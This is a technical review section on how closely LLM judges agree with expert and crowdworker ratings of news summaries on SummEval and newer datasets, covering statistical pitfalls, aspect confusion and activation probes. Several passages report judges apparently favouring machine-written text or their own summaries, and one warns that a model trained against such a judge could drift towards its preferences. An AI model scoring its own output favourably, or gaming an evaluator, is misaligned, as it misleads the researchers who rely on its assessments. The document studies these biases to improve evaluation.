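The result for close pairs is weaker than it looks because Shen and colleagues set the baseline for random guessing too low. They put it at 3.67 correct choices out of 11, which assumes a tie is as likely as a win for either system. Two systems rarely tie over 100 articles, so guessing by coin toss would give about 5.5 correct choices. On a single aspect, it would give 7 or more about 27% of the time.

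But many of these pairs have no clear right answer, so they reveal little about how good the judge is. In 28 of the 44 comparisons (11 pairs on four aspects), the experts split their points 55 to 45 or closer. On relevance, they split them 49.5 to 50.5 between BART and Pegasus, so a judge that slightly preferred BART was marked wrong. In one case their points were tied, and any preference counted as a mistake.

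Other errors clearly come from the LLM judge. The experts rated GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, much more coherent than a system called Bottom-Up, with averages of 3.63 and 2.73. GPT-4 reversed the order, giving 2.99 to GPT-2 and 4.05 to Bottom-Up. ChatGPT also preferred Bottom-Up when shown the summaries side by side, while the experts' points split 76 to 24 in favour of GPT-2. Range restriction can't explain this error, because the two systems are far apart on coherence even though they are adjacent in the overall ranking.

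### Agreement within one system's summaries

Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each system, over its 100 summaries. Spearman's rho between ChatGPT and the experts ranged from -0.09 for T5 to 0.53 for GPT-2 on consistency, and from 0.17 to 0.46 on coherence. With samples of that size, the measured correlations for 12 systems would often span nearly 0.3 by chance even if the true correlations were equal. The spread on coherence may therefore be due to chance, but the spread on consistency is about twice as wide.

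They then tested whether agreement falls as systems improve. For each of the 12 systems, they calculated the average human score and the judge's correlation with the experts on that system's summaries. They correlated these two numbers across the systems and called the result a meta-correlation. A value near zero means that the judge agrees with the experts equally well on good and bad systems, and a negative value means that it agrees less on the good ones.

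| Aspect | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | BARTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | -0.04 | -0.53 | -0.92 | 0.00 |
| Consistency | -0.81 | -0.60 | -0.27 | -0.49 |
| Fluency | -0.75 | -0.84 | 0.15 | -0.42 |
| Relevance | -0.56 | -0.96 | -0.77 | -0.42 |

(These are Spearman coefficients. GPT-4's figure for consistency covers 11 systems, because it gave every summary by the twelfth a 5 and left the correlation undefined.)

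Three other ChatGPT prompts also had negative meta-correlations for consistency, from -0.55 to -0.75, so the pattern doesn't depend on one prompt's wording. Shen and colleagues conclude that LLM judges become less reliable as summaries improve and could mislead researchers as better systems appear.

Range restriction probably explains much of the pattern on consistency. The experts gave T5 an average of 4.93. Three experts score each summary, so a single score below 5 lowers the summary's average by at least a third of a point, and at most about 21 of T5's 100 summaries can average below 5. GPT-2 averages 3.40, which leaves far more variation to detect. Even ROUGE-1, which doesn't measure accuracy, agrees somewhat less with the experts on the more consistent systems.

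ChatGPT's weakness as a judge also partly explains the low correlations. On the consistency of summaries by T5, BART and Pegasus, its correlations with the experts were -0.09, -0.07 and 0.00, while GPT-4's were 0.39, 0.35 and 0.36. Few of these summaries were flawed, but GPT-4 still found some of those that were. Both models' ratings were compared with the same human scores for the same summaries, so the spread of those scores can't explain the difference between the models.

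The most extreme result, GPT-4's -0.96 on relevance, seems to come from a restricted range in the judge's scores rather than the experts' scores. The experts gave Pegasus an average of 4.26 for relevance, which leaves plenty of room for differences between summaries, but GPT-4 gave it an average of 4.96. If GPT-4's scores were whole numbers, at most about four of the 100 Pegasus summaries got less than a 5. The correlation between GPT-4's scores for these summaries and the experts' was 0.005. GPT-4 also gave the other top systems averages of at least 4.95. A finer scale or an average of repeated answers might have recovered some of the differences.

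On coherence, BARTScore's agreement with the experts declined steeply for better systems, but ChatGPT's did not decline on the same summaries and ratings, so the human scores do not fully explain the declines. To find out how much of each decline comes from range restriction, a researcher could calculate the spread of the experts' scores for each system from the public data and apply the formula. Shen and colleagues did not do this, and their claim that the judges themselves get worse is stronger than their evidence.

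When someone compares good systems, agreement is low whether the true differences are small or the judge gives nearly everything a 5. Averaging over more articles can help in the first case but won't help much in the second.

Shen and colleagues suggest a check that needs no human ratings, which is to score a system's summaries with two different prompts and see whether the scores agree. For systems where ChatGPT's two sets of scores correlated well, its scores from the reason-first prompt also tended to correlate with the experts'. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.69 for consistency and 0.73 for fluency, but only 0.34 for coherence and 0.17 for relevance. A narrow spread of quality lowers both kinds of agreement, so the check may mainly detect sets of summaries that are similar in quality, though that would still be a useful warning.

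### Human-written and machine-written summaries

The summarization systems in SummEval date from 2019 or earlier, but people now mostly want to judge summaries written by LLMs. An LLM judge could fail on these in a new way, by favouring text like its own.

Liu and colleagues tested whether G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge, favors summaries written by an LLM. They used pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that people had already compared for other researchers. They divided the pairs into those where people preferred the freelancer's summary, those where people preferred GPT-3.5's and those where people saw no difference. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the freelancer's.

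GPT-4 partly followed the human preferences, since it scored the freelancers' summaries higher when people preferred them than when people did not. The annotators also agreed with one another hardly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so different annotators could have reversed many of the preferences for the freelancers' summaries. GPT-4's disagreement with those preferences is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

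But unreliable preferences don't explain why GPT-3.5 led in every group. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the original human raters found the summaries broadly comparable in quality. If they were right, GPT-3.5's consistent lead suggests some bias towards machine-written text, but the experiment can't show how much, and Liu and colleagues call it preliminary. They also warn that a model trained to score well with such a judge could drift towards the judge's preferences.

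LLM judges may favour LLM summaries over human ones because they prefer predictable text. Stureborg's team found this preference in GPT-4's ratings of SummEval, and LLMs tend to write text that is predictable to other LLMs. However, the team measured the preference on summaries from older systems, so extending it to modern summaries is an inference.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine LLM judges on pairs of summaries, one written by a human and one by a model. Eight have between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and the ninth is GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a set of how-to articles. Judges often prefer longer texts, so the researchers kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models to write about 100. They showed the judges each pair in both orders and counted a preference only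 if the judge chose the same summary both times.

The judges rarely chose the human summary. Every judge except the smallest preferred the machine's summary most strongly when it shared few words and phrases with the human one. This pattern also held for summaries written by a model with only 1 billion parameters. As the two summaries became more alike, the judges increasingly chose by position, with the larger judges tending to pick the summary shown second and the smaller ones the summary shown first.

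Fang and colleagues interpret this as a bias, but they collected no human preferences for the pairs, so their study shows what these judges prefer but not that people would disagree. Many of CNN/DailyMail's human-written highlights are poor summaries, and a machine's summary that shares little with them may often be better. The pairs with the most overlap were also unusual, because the researchers made them by asking models to reword the human summary while keeping its long phrases. That left a judge little basis for choosing between the two.

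### Newer judges on newer summaries

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports nearly the opposite preference. Five LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5) ranked six summaries of each text, one written by a person and one by each judge. The judges preferred the human summary to each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of text. Crowdworkers also preferred it, in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

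These judges are far larger than those in Fang's study. They also rated the summaries on defined qualities before ranking them, whereas Fang's team only asked theirs to pick the best one. The human summaries were different too, and included professional synopses and official summaries of laws. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so we can't conclude from the two studies that larger models are free of the bias.

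The headline comparison also leaves out each judge's ratings of its own summaries. Adding them back reduced the human lead for every model. On faithfulness, for example, people's summaries led Claude's by 0.49 points without Claude's own ratings and by 0.26 with them. Since Claude was one of five judges, it must have rated its own summaries about 1.15 points more favourably, relative to people's, than the other four judges did on average. At least one of the most capable models in the study therefore still shows some self-preference.

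The same study measured how closely each judge's ranking of the six summaries matched the human ranking. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across the judges and four qualities (informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness). This is well above the 0.42 Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on SummEval, and seems to contradict the prediction that judges would struggle as summaries improved.

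However, only 200 of the 1,820 texts are news, each a set of English articles about the same event. Another 720 are European Union laws in 24 languages, and 900 are Chinese novels, scientific papers or recorded academic talks. The published tau values combine all of them, so the value for news alone could be higher or lower.

The human ranking was also unusually consistent. Three crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged their scores and sorted the summaries by the result. Of the 787 people who took the entry test, the researchers admitted only the 167 whose scores correlated at 0.65 or more with an expert's on every quality. They later excluded anyone whose correlation with the other workers fell below 0.60. Averaging and screening make the human ranking more consistent, so a judge can agree with it more closely. On the news texts, alpha among the workers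 was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.07 for the freelancers' summaries.

The mix of summaries may also have raised agreement, because five of the 15 pairs for each text compare the human summary with a machine's. If the judge and the crowdworkers always put the human summary first and ordered the rest at random, tau would average 0.33. This can't explain the whole result. On coherence, the workers rated the human summaries below GPT's and Claude's on average, and tau was still 0.70 to 0.78.

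A second measure in the study is less favourable. The judges' rankings matched the majority human preference on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs, which would mean a tau of only 0.43 to 0.68 if there were no ties. For Kimi on coherence, the reported tau is 0.73, but the pairwise agreement of 71.5% would imply 0.43. The two measures use slightly different human references and may treat ties differently, but the gap is large enough that the lower range is safer to rely on.

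Even the lower range starts at about the level GPT-4 reached on SummEval in 2023. Summaries by strong modern models therefore don't necessarily reduce a judge's agreement with people to near zero, although GPT-4's results for Pegasus might suggest that they do. The newer judges may be better, but they also saw all six summaries at once, which makes small differences easier to notice than scoring one summary at a time.

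## How agreement differs between coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance

An average over the four aspects can hide large differences. In Gao and colleagues' test, ChatGPT agreed with the experts much more closely on coherence than on fluency. Readers can't allow for this by assuming that every judge does best on coherence and worst on fluency, because some studies find nearly the opposite order.

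### Which orderings are stable

The table below compares agreement on each aspect across seven studies. They include *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 analyse each SummEval summary before rating it, and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues). The studies use different coefficients, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

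| Study | Judge | Coefficient | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT | rho, summary level | 0.561 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.433 |
| Liu and colleagues, final version | GPT-4 | rho, summary level | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |
| Shen and colleagues | ChatGPT, reason and then score | rho, dataset level | 0.388 | 0.423 | 0.285 | 0.448 |
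| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4, reason and then score | rho, dataset level | 0.427 | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.448 |
| Chiang and Lee | ChatGPT, analysis and then score | r, dataset level | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, analysis and then score | r | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.406 | 0.501 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4, analysis and then score | r | 0.572 | 0.752 | 0.617 | 0.588 |
| Laddha and colleagues | Phi-4 | rho, dataset level | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.423 | 0.482 |
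| Haldar and colleagues | Gemma-3 | tau, dataset level | 0.432 | 0.393 | 0.251 | 0.438 |
| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen-3.5 | tau, dataset level | 0.418 | 0.375 | 0.299 | 0.408 |

Judges agree with the experts more on coherence than on fluency in eight of the ten rows, which is the most stable result. In both exceptions, GPT-4 generated reasoning before its score, and its agreement with the experts was lowest on coherence and highest on consistency. The rank of relevance varies, from first in two rows to last in one.

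GPT-4 may have done so well on consistency because it reasoned before scoring, which plausibly helps with checking facts. Hu and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 analysed the summary first instead of giving only a score, r rose from 0.352 to 0.573 on consistency but only from 0.362 to 0.406 on fluency. The GPT-4 studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess. Prompt wording can also change how the aspects rank. With Microsoft's revised prompts, fluency went from GPT-4's lowest correlation to its highest.

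### A few bad summaries carry much of the correlation

SummEval's experts found few problems with consistency or fluency. Haldar and colleagues took the median of the three expert ratings for each summary. The median was 3 or lower for 51% of summaries on coherence and 31% on relevance, but only 10% on consistency and 9% on fluency. On fluency, 86% of summaries had a median of 5, the top rating.

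With ratings this skewed, a small group of summaries supplies most of the variance. Suppose 90% of summaries score 5 for consistency and 10% score 3, so the mean is 4.8. The high-scoring summaries are 0.2 above the mean and contribute 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 to the variance. The low-scoring ones are 1.8 below it and contribute 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.324, which is 90% of the variance the judge has to predict.

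The skew also lowers the correlation for a judge of a given skill, much as range restriction does. If a judge's scores for good summaries average one standard deviation higher than its scores for bad ones, its r is 0.45 when half the summaries are bad but 0.29 when a tenth are, although it separates good from bad equally well in both cases.

Summary-level correlations are especially fragile, because an average article has only one or two summaries with low consistency ratings. For example, if the experts give 15 summaries of an article a 5 and one summary a 2, and the judge's scores never tie, rho depends only on where the judge ranks the summary rated 2. Ranking it last gives a rho of 0.42, the highest value possible. Ranking it fifth from last gives 0.20, and ranking it first gives -0.42.

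The order of the aspects can depend on whether agreement is measured with Pearson's r or Spearman's rho, because the two treat bad summaries differently. When Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT choose among five scores, each with a description, its rho was 0.424 for coherence, 0.384 for relevance, and 0.343 for both consistency and fluency. Pearson's r for the same ratings put consistency first, at 0.487, followed by fluency at 0.431, coherence at 0.416 and relevance at 0.395. Pearson's r gives a summary more weight the further its score lies from the mean, whereas rho uses ranks, and a summary that scores 1 sits only slightly below one that scores 4. The higher r for consistency may mean that ChatGPT caught serious factual errors more reliably than minor ones.

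### Why alpha is negative on fluency

In Haldar's study, Krippendorff's alpha was close to 0.5 for both judges on coherence and relevance. On fluency it was negative for both, even though Kendall's tau was positive.

Alpha compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In its simplest form, Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two ratings of the same summary. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole pool, whichever summaries they belong to. Alpha is negative when the two ratings of the same summary differ more, on average, than two ratings drawn at random from the pool.

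A difference in level alone can cause this. Say the experts rate five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both rate the same summary lowest, so rho and tau-b are both 1. But their ratings always differ by two points, so Dₒ is 4, while Dₑ is only 2.58 because many of the pooled ratings are equal. Alpha is 1 − 4/2.58, or −0.55. Haldar's team used a version for ordered categories, which gives the same result here.

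The real fluency ratings follow this pattern. When the judges disagreed with the experts, they usually scored lower. Gemma-3 matched the experts' score exactly on 13% of summaries and Qwen-3.5 on 25%, whereas always answering 5 would have matched 86%. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed. It reserved a 5 for summaries with no formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. The experts' definition of fluency also mentioned capitalisation errors, but they evidently overlooked the missing capitals, so on this point the judges may have followed the definition more literally than the experts did.

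The fluency taus of 0.251 for Gemma-3 and 0.299 for Qwen-3.5 also understate how well the judges agreed with the experts, because most pairs of summaries tie. Since 86% of summaries have a median of 5, at least 74% of all pairs tie (0.86 squared). A judge that never gave tied scores could reach a tau-b of only about 0.51, even if it ordered all the remaining pairs correctly. Gemma-3's tau therefore implies that it agreed with the experts on the order of about 75% of the pairs they rated differently, and Qwen-3.5's implies about 80%. For coherence, the share is about 74% for both models if the medians are spread fairly evenly over the five scores, so by this measure the judges did no worse on fluency than on coherence.

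The experts' agreement with one another also varied by dimension. Haldar's team compared each expert with the median of the other two and found an average alpha of 0.749 for consistency, 0.601 for coherence, 0.571 for fluency and 0.416 for relevance. On relevance, both judges agreed slightly better than this with the median of all three experts, at 0.472 and 0.509. A median of three is less noisy than a median of two, which favours the judges, but their modest relevance figures are probably not far below what one expert would get.

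### What the judges' activations contain

Haldar's main question was whether a judge's network contains information about quality that its score leaves out. The researchers recorded the activations, the numbers passing between the network's layers, just before the model gave its score. They then used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one summary. For each aspect, they selected between 42 and 87 features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated high, or on those they had rated low.

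Next they trained a probe for each aspect, a simple regression that predicts the expert rating from the selected features. They trained each probe on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. Because the probes, unlike the judges, were fitted to expert ratings, the team also trained a control regression that used only the probabilities the judge gave to the scores 1 to 5. The table gives alpha on the 320 test summaries.

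| Aspect | Gemma-3: own score | Gemma-3: refitted score | Gemma-3: probe | Qwen-3.5: own score | Qwen-3.5: refitted score | Qwen-3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | -0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 | -0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

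On fluency, refitting the judge's score closed between 70% and 82% of the gap between the judge and the probe, so the negative alpha was mostly a problem of scale, which a few hundred human ratings might correct. The probes still did better by about 0.2, so the activations held some information that the score did not. The probes were also clearly better on coherence. On relevance their gain was small enough that it could be due to chance, and on consistency Gemma-3's own score beat its probe.

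The training and test sets contained summaries by the same 16 systems, so a probe could have learned to recognise a good system instead of a good summary. A probe based on surface properties such as length and punctuation, which would reveal much of a system's style, never reached an alpha above 0.138. Recognising systems by these properties alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The experiment also doesn't establish that the judge uses the probed features when it picks a score.

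### Whether the scores measure the named aspect

A judge's scores can correlate with the experts' coherence ratings even if it isn't assessing coherence, because summaries that are good in one way tend to be good in others. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four aspects in one answer, its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings.

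Stureborg's team calls this anchoring, since the model's earlier scores are in its context when it generates the next one. The shared prompt can't be the only cause, because when Hu and colleagues used a separate prompt for each aspect, GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects still correlated with each other far more than the experts' did. Its scores for one aspect sometimes agreed better with the experts' ratings of another.

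Newer models don't consistently do worse when one prompt covers all four dimensions. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, compared this method with scoring each dimension separately on SummEval. Scoring them together lowered the mean tau from 0.461 to 0.414 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.441 to 0.430 for Gemma-3-27B, but raised it from 0.418 to 0.422 for Qwen3-32B. Researchers still use both methods. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a single SummEval prompt to get all four scores, while *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Stureborg's work as a reason to judge criteria separately.

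When Stureborg's team left the article out of GPT-3.5's prompt, the loss of agreement also varied by aspect. These are the values of tau:

| Aspect | With article | Without article | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.346 | 0.291 | 84% |
| Consistency | 0.250 | 0.167 | 67% |
| Fluency | 0.237 | 0.212 | 89% |
| Relevance | 0.330 | 0.183 | 55% |

GPT-3.5 kept two thirds of its agreement on consistency even without the article to check the summaries against. Garbled sentences probably helped it guess which summaries contained errors. On relevance, some of the remaining agreement may be legitimate, because the experts' definition penalises repetition, which is visible in the summary alone. But the judge kept more than half of its usual agreement on relevance without the article, so a tau of 0.330 is weak evidence that it compares summaries with their sources well.

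Hu's team also damaged good texts in specific ways and measured how far GPT-3.5's scores fell. Of the 1,000 texts, 200 were news summaries. Human annotators reviewed a sample to check which aspects each kind of damage should affect. The table shows the average drop in points for three kinds of damage.

| Damage | Coherence | Fluency | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences swapped | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
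| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.27 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.91 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

Swapping sentences should hurt coherence, but it barely changed GPT-3.5's coherence scores. False facts should not affect coherence or fluency, yet they lowered each score by almost three points. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage relevant to the criterion, but irrelevant damage also affected it more. Hu's team tried telling the models to use only the stated criterion, having them list the relevant problems first, and having them check their own answers, but none of these worked reliably.

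Two years later, Li and Chaturvedi found the same problem in current models, including GPT-5.4 Mini. For each aspect, they split the summaries into those whose expert rating was close to their ratings on the other aspects and those whose ratings diverged. A judge that assessed only the named aspect should agree with the experts equally well on both groups. The difference in agreement was statistically significant on all four aspects in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and method, and on three aspects in the other two. Llama-3.3-70B had a mean tau of about 0.60 where the ratings were similar and 0.30 where they diverged.

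Faulty human ratings are unlikely to explain the result, even if an expert rating that differs from the others might seem more likely to be a mistake. Li and Chaturvedi found similar agreement among the experts in both groups. They also tested FactScore, which splits a summary into single claims and checks each against the article. Faulty ratings would have affected both FactScore and ordinary prompts, but FactScore's difference on consistency was only 0.05 to 0.06 and not significant, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for ordinary prompts with the same models. As in Hu's study, telling the models to ignore the other aspects did not help. Having a model delete irrelevant remarks from its reasoning and score again reduced the difference by 0.01 to 0.04.

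Some overlap between aspects is reasonable, since *OpeNLGauge* (2025) describes coherence as involving consistency and relevance. People also let their opinion of one quality affect how they score another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the average LLM judge did this about as much as the more susceptible group of human raters.

The judges' activations also suggest that the named aspect makes some difference. When Haldar's team selected features twice for the same aspect, using different halves of the training data, the two sets overlapped by 86% in Gemma-3 and 83% in Qwen-3.5. For two different aspects, the overlap was 62% and 40% respectively. The team also argues that the judges' scores separate the aspects about as sharply as the experts' do, but this is less convincing because it relies on alpha, which is a poor measure of whether a rater tells aspects apart.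 The experts' coherence and consistency ratings have a positive correlation of 0.315, but alpha between them is negative, largely because the experts gave much higher marks for consistency.

### What an average hides

Two judges with nearly the same average correlation can suit different purposes. ChatGPT had a mean r of 0.524 in Chiang and Lee's test when it analysed the summary first, and GPT-4 had a mean r of 0.527 in Shen and colleagues' test, which left out the four extractive systems. ChatGPT's correlation was much higher on coherence (0.635 compared with 0.461), while GPT-4's was higher on consistency (0.618 compared with 0.537) and fluency (0.600 compared with 0.479). A newspaper that wanted to catch false statements would therefore have reason to prefer GPT-4.

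Reporting only the best aspect is more misleading. A paper that gave only Phi-4's rho of 0.619 on coherence would make the model look much better than its mean of 0.520 across aspects does.

An average can also overstate a judge's ability. A judge that reproduced the experts' coherence scores perfectly and then repeated them as its consistency scores would have an r of 1 on coherence and 0.315 on consistency. Its mean over the two aspects would be 0.66, even though it had not checked any facts.

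## Which human raters the judge agrees with

Nearly every correlation reported so far uses the ratings of SummEval's three experts. Fabbri and colleagues found that the experts' average scores are almost uncorrelated with those of the five crowdworkers, so no judge can agree closely with both panels. A judge that correlates at 0.8 with one panel can reach at most about 0.6 with the other.

### Experts and crowdworkers

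The crowdworkers hardly distinguished between the three summaries of the Buckingham Palace story. They gave the clear summary average scores of 3.4 to 3.8, while the experts gave it 5.0 on every dimension. For the summary with factual errors, the workers gave 3.4 for consistency and the experts gave 2.0. For the summary that repeated "camera", the workers gave 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency, while the experts gave 1.7 and 5.0. Fabbri and colleagues think the workers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. They may be right, but the workers still scored that summary lowest on fluency.

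The experts at first agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. Their alpha reached 0.71 only after the second round, when they could see one another's scores. If two experts' scores were within a point of each other and the third was an outlier, as with 5, 4 and 1, only the third expert rechecked the score. Otherwise, all three did.

This procedure targeted the large disagreements, which lower alpha most, so changing a fairly small number of scores could have produced much of the rise. Agreement also differed between aspects, which the single figure of 0.71 doesn't show. Narayanan calculates an alpha of 0.55 on coherence and 0.40 on relevance from the final expert ratings. The crowdworkers' alphas are 0.50 and 0.49, so even after the review, the experts agreed with one another about relevance less than the crowdworkers did.

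### One judge against both panels

Narayanan tested how the split between the panels affects a judge's reported agreement. She had six Qwen2.5 models score all 1,600 summaries, then correlated each model's scores with the experts' average and again with the crowdworkers' average, changing nothing else. The table gives Pearson's r over all the summaries, averaged over the four aspects.

| Judge | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
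|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3 billion | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14 billion | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32 billion | 0.550 | 0.039 |

Agreement with the experts mostly rises with model size, apart from a dip at 3 billion parameters that Narayanan attributes to sensitivity to the prompt. Agreement with the crowdworkers stays near zero at every size. For the largest model, r is between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, depending on the aspect, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

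The experts' average correlates with the crowdworkers' average at an r of only 0.01 to 0.07, no better than the 32-billion-parameter model does, so a weak judge does not explain the low agreement with crowdworkers. The workers did not answer at random either, since one worker's scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four.

Narayanan also checked two simpler explanations. If the workers had let an overall impression influence all four scores, their overall average should correlate with the experts' overall average, but the correlation is only 0.068. If they had rewarded long or short summaries, their scores should correlate with length, but that correlation is at most 0.087.

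Narayanan cites a precedent from machine translation. Professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics matched the professionals' rankings more closely.

### Differences between systems and between articles

To find out what each panel's scores depend on, Narayanan used eta squared (η²), the share of the variance in scores explained by which group each summary belongs to. She grouped the summaries first by the system that wrote them and then by the article they summarise. The η² by system would be 0 if all 16 systems had the same average score, and 1 if the systems differed but every summary by a given system got the same score.

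Random scores give a value above 0 on average, because group means differ a little by chance. With 1,600 summaries, the expected value is 15/1,599, or 0.009, when the groups are the 16 systems, and 99/1,599, or 0.062, when they are the 100 articles.

| Aspect | Experts, by system | Experts, by article | Crowd, by system | Crowd, by article | 32B judge, by system | 32B judge, by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
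| Coherence | 0.300 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.128 | 0.381 | 0.161 |
| Consistency | 0.339 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.155 | 0.449 | 0.128 |
| Fluency | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.425 | 0.140 |
| Relevance | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.152 | 0.323 | 0.178 |

The experts' scores clearly separate the systems, but the crowdworkers' scores separate them no better than random numbers would. A developer who averaged the workers' ratings over all 100 articles would therefore learn nothing about which system was best. The workers did rate the summaries of some articles higher than those of others, whichever system wrote them, and these differences are larger than chance can explain.

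The judge's scores depend on which system wrote the summary even more than the experts' scores do. A preference for longer summaries could explain only a small part of this. The systems differ a lot in length and the judge's scores rise with length, but removing the effect of length lowers the judge's average η² by system only from 0.395 to 0.369.

The expert and crowdworker panels differed in procedure as well as training, because only the experts had a second round, and Narayanan can't tell which difference matters. She does not claim that the experts are right, and she warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. A low η² by system is a problem only for someone who wants to rank systems. She tested one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, and her criteria were reworded from G-Eval's rather than taken from the instructions the raters saw.

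### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

People often defend a moderate correlation by arguing that human ratings are noisy, so no judge could match them perfectly. Reliability measures how noisy the ratings are. A panel's average score for a summary can be treated as a part that another panel of the same kind would reproduce, plus noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in these scores that comes from the reproducible part.

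One can estimate it from R₁, the correlation between two single raters. The reliability of an average over k raters is then

Rₖ = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

For the experts on coherence, Narayanan found an R₁ of 0.559. With three raters that gives 1.677/2.118, or 0.79.

A judge that exactly reproduced the consistent part of the human scores would still correlate with the panel's average at only √Rₖ, because the human scores also contain noise. For coherence, this ceiling is √0.79, or 0.890.

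Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the judge would agree with noise-free ratings from the same kind of panel. On coherence, the 32-billion judge had an r of 0.568 with the experts and the ceiling is 0.890, which gives an estimate of 0.64. This assumes that the judge's own scores are free of noise. The same prompt always gives the same score here, but a reworded prompt would change the scores. If their reliability were 0.9, dividing by √0.9 as well would raise the estimate to 0.67.

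| Aspect | Judge with experts | Ceiling | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.890 | 0.64 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.982 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.943 | 0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.845 | 0.70 |

Correcting for noise in the expert ratings moves relevance ahead of consistency. It doesn't bring the judge's correlation close to 1 on any aspect, so the noise explains only a small part of the shortfall. It might explain somewhat more if the experts had worked independently, because their second round made them more consistent, which raises the ceiling and shrinks the correction.

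The correction can't show whether a panel measures the right thing. Suppose five people asked to rate coherence all carefully rated length instead. Their reliability would be excellent and their ceiling close to 1, but their scores would contain no information about coherence. SummEval's crowdworkers have a reliability of about 0.83 and a ceiling of about 0.91, slightly above the experts' ceiling on coherence and relevance. Dividing the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence, 0.030, by 0.911 raises it only to 0.033. Someone with only the crowd ratings would conclude that the ratings were sound and the judge was useless.

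Given the reliability figures, the crowd workers' ratings are also harder to explain than they seemed from the analysis by article. System and article together account for 13% of the variance in the workers' average coherence scores, and noise accounts for about 17%. The other 70% comes from differences between individual summaries that the workers agreed on, but that are almost unrelated to the experts' scores or the systems. It is hard to think of a quality of the summaries that would produce this pattern.

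A mix-up in the data could explain this pattern, though there is no direct evidence of one. If each set of five worker ratings had been attached to the wrong summary of the same article, the workers would still agree with one another and the articles would still differ, but the ratings would no longer be related to which system wrote the summary. Narayanan confirmed that the workers' alpha in her copy of the data matched the published value, but that check would not detect this error, because the mix-up would leave alpha unchanged.

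### Judges and single experts

A researcher who would otherwise hire one more rater needs to know how the judge compares with a single person. Gao and colleagues report correlations of 0.61 to 0.89 for single experts, but these overstate agreement because each expert is compared with an average that includes their own scores. If three raters' scores have the same spread and any two of them correlate at r, each rater correlates with the average of all three at √[(1 + 2r)/3]. Even if all three scored at random, so that r was 0, each would correlate with the average at 0.58, which is higher than ChatGPT's correlation on any aspect.

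For a fairer baseline that leaves out the rater's own scores, Narayanan correlated each expert with the average of the other two. The mean correlations were 0.934 for consistency, 0.794 for fluency, 0.722 for coherence and 0.595 for relevance. Her 32-billion-parameter judge's correlations were far lower for consistency (0.605) and fluency (0.433), clearly lower for coherence (0.568) and about the same for relevance (0.594).

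This comparison is inexact for two reasons. The judge had an easier target because its scores were compared with an average of three experts instead of two. Against two experts, its relevance figure would be about 0.56. But the experts had an advantage too, because they saw one another's scores before settling on their own.

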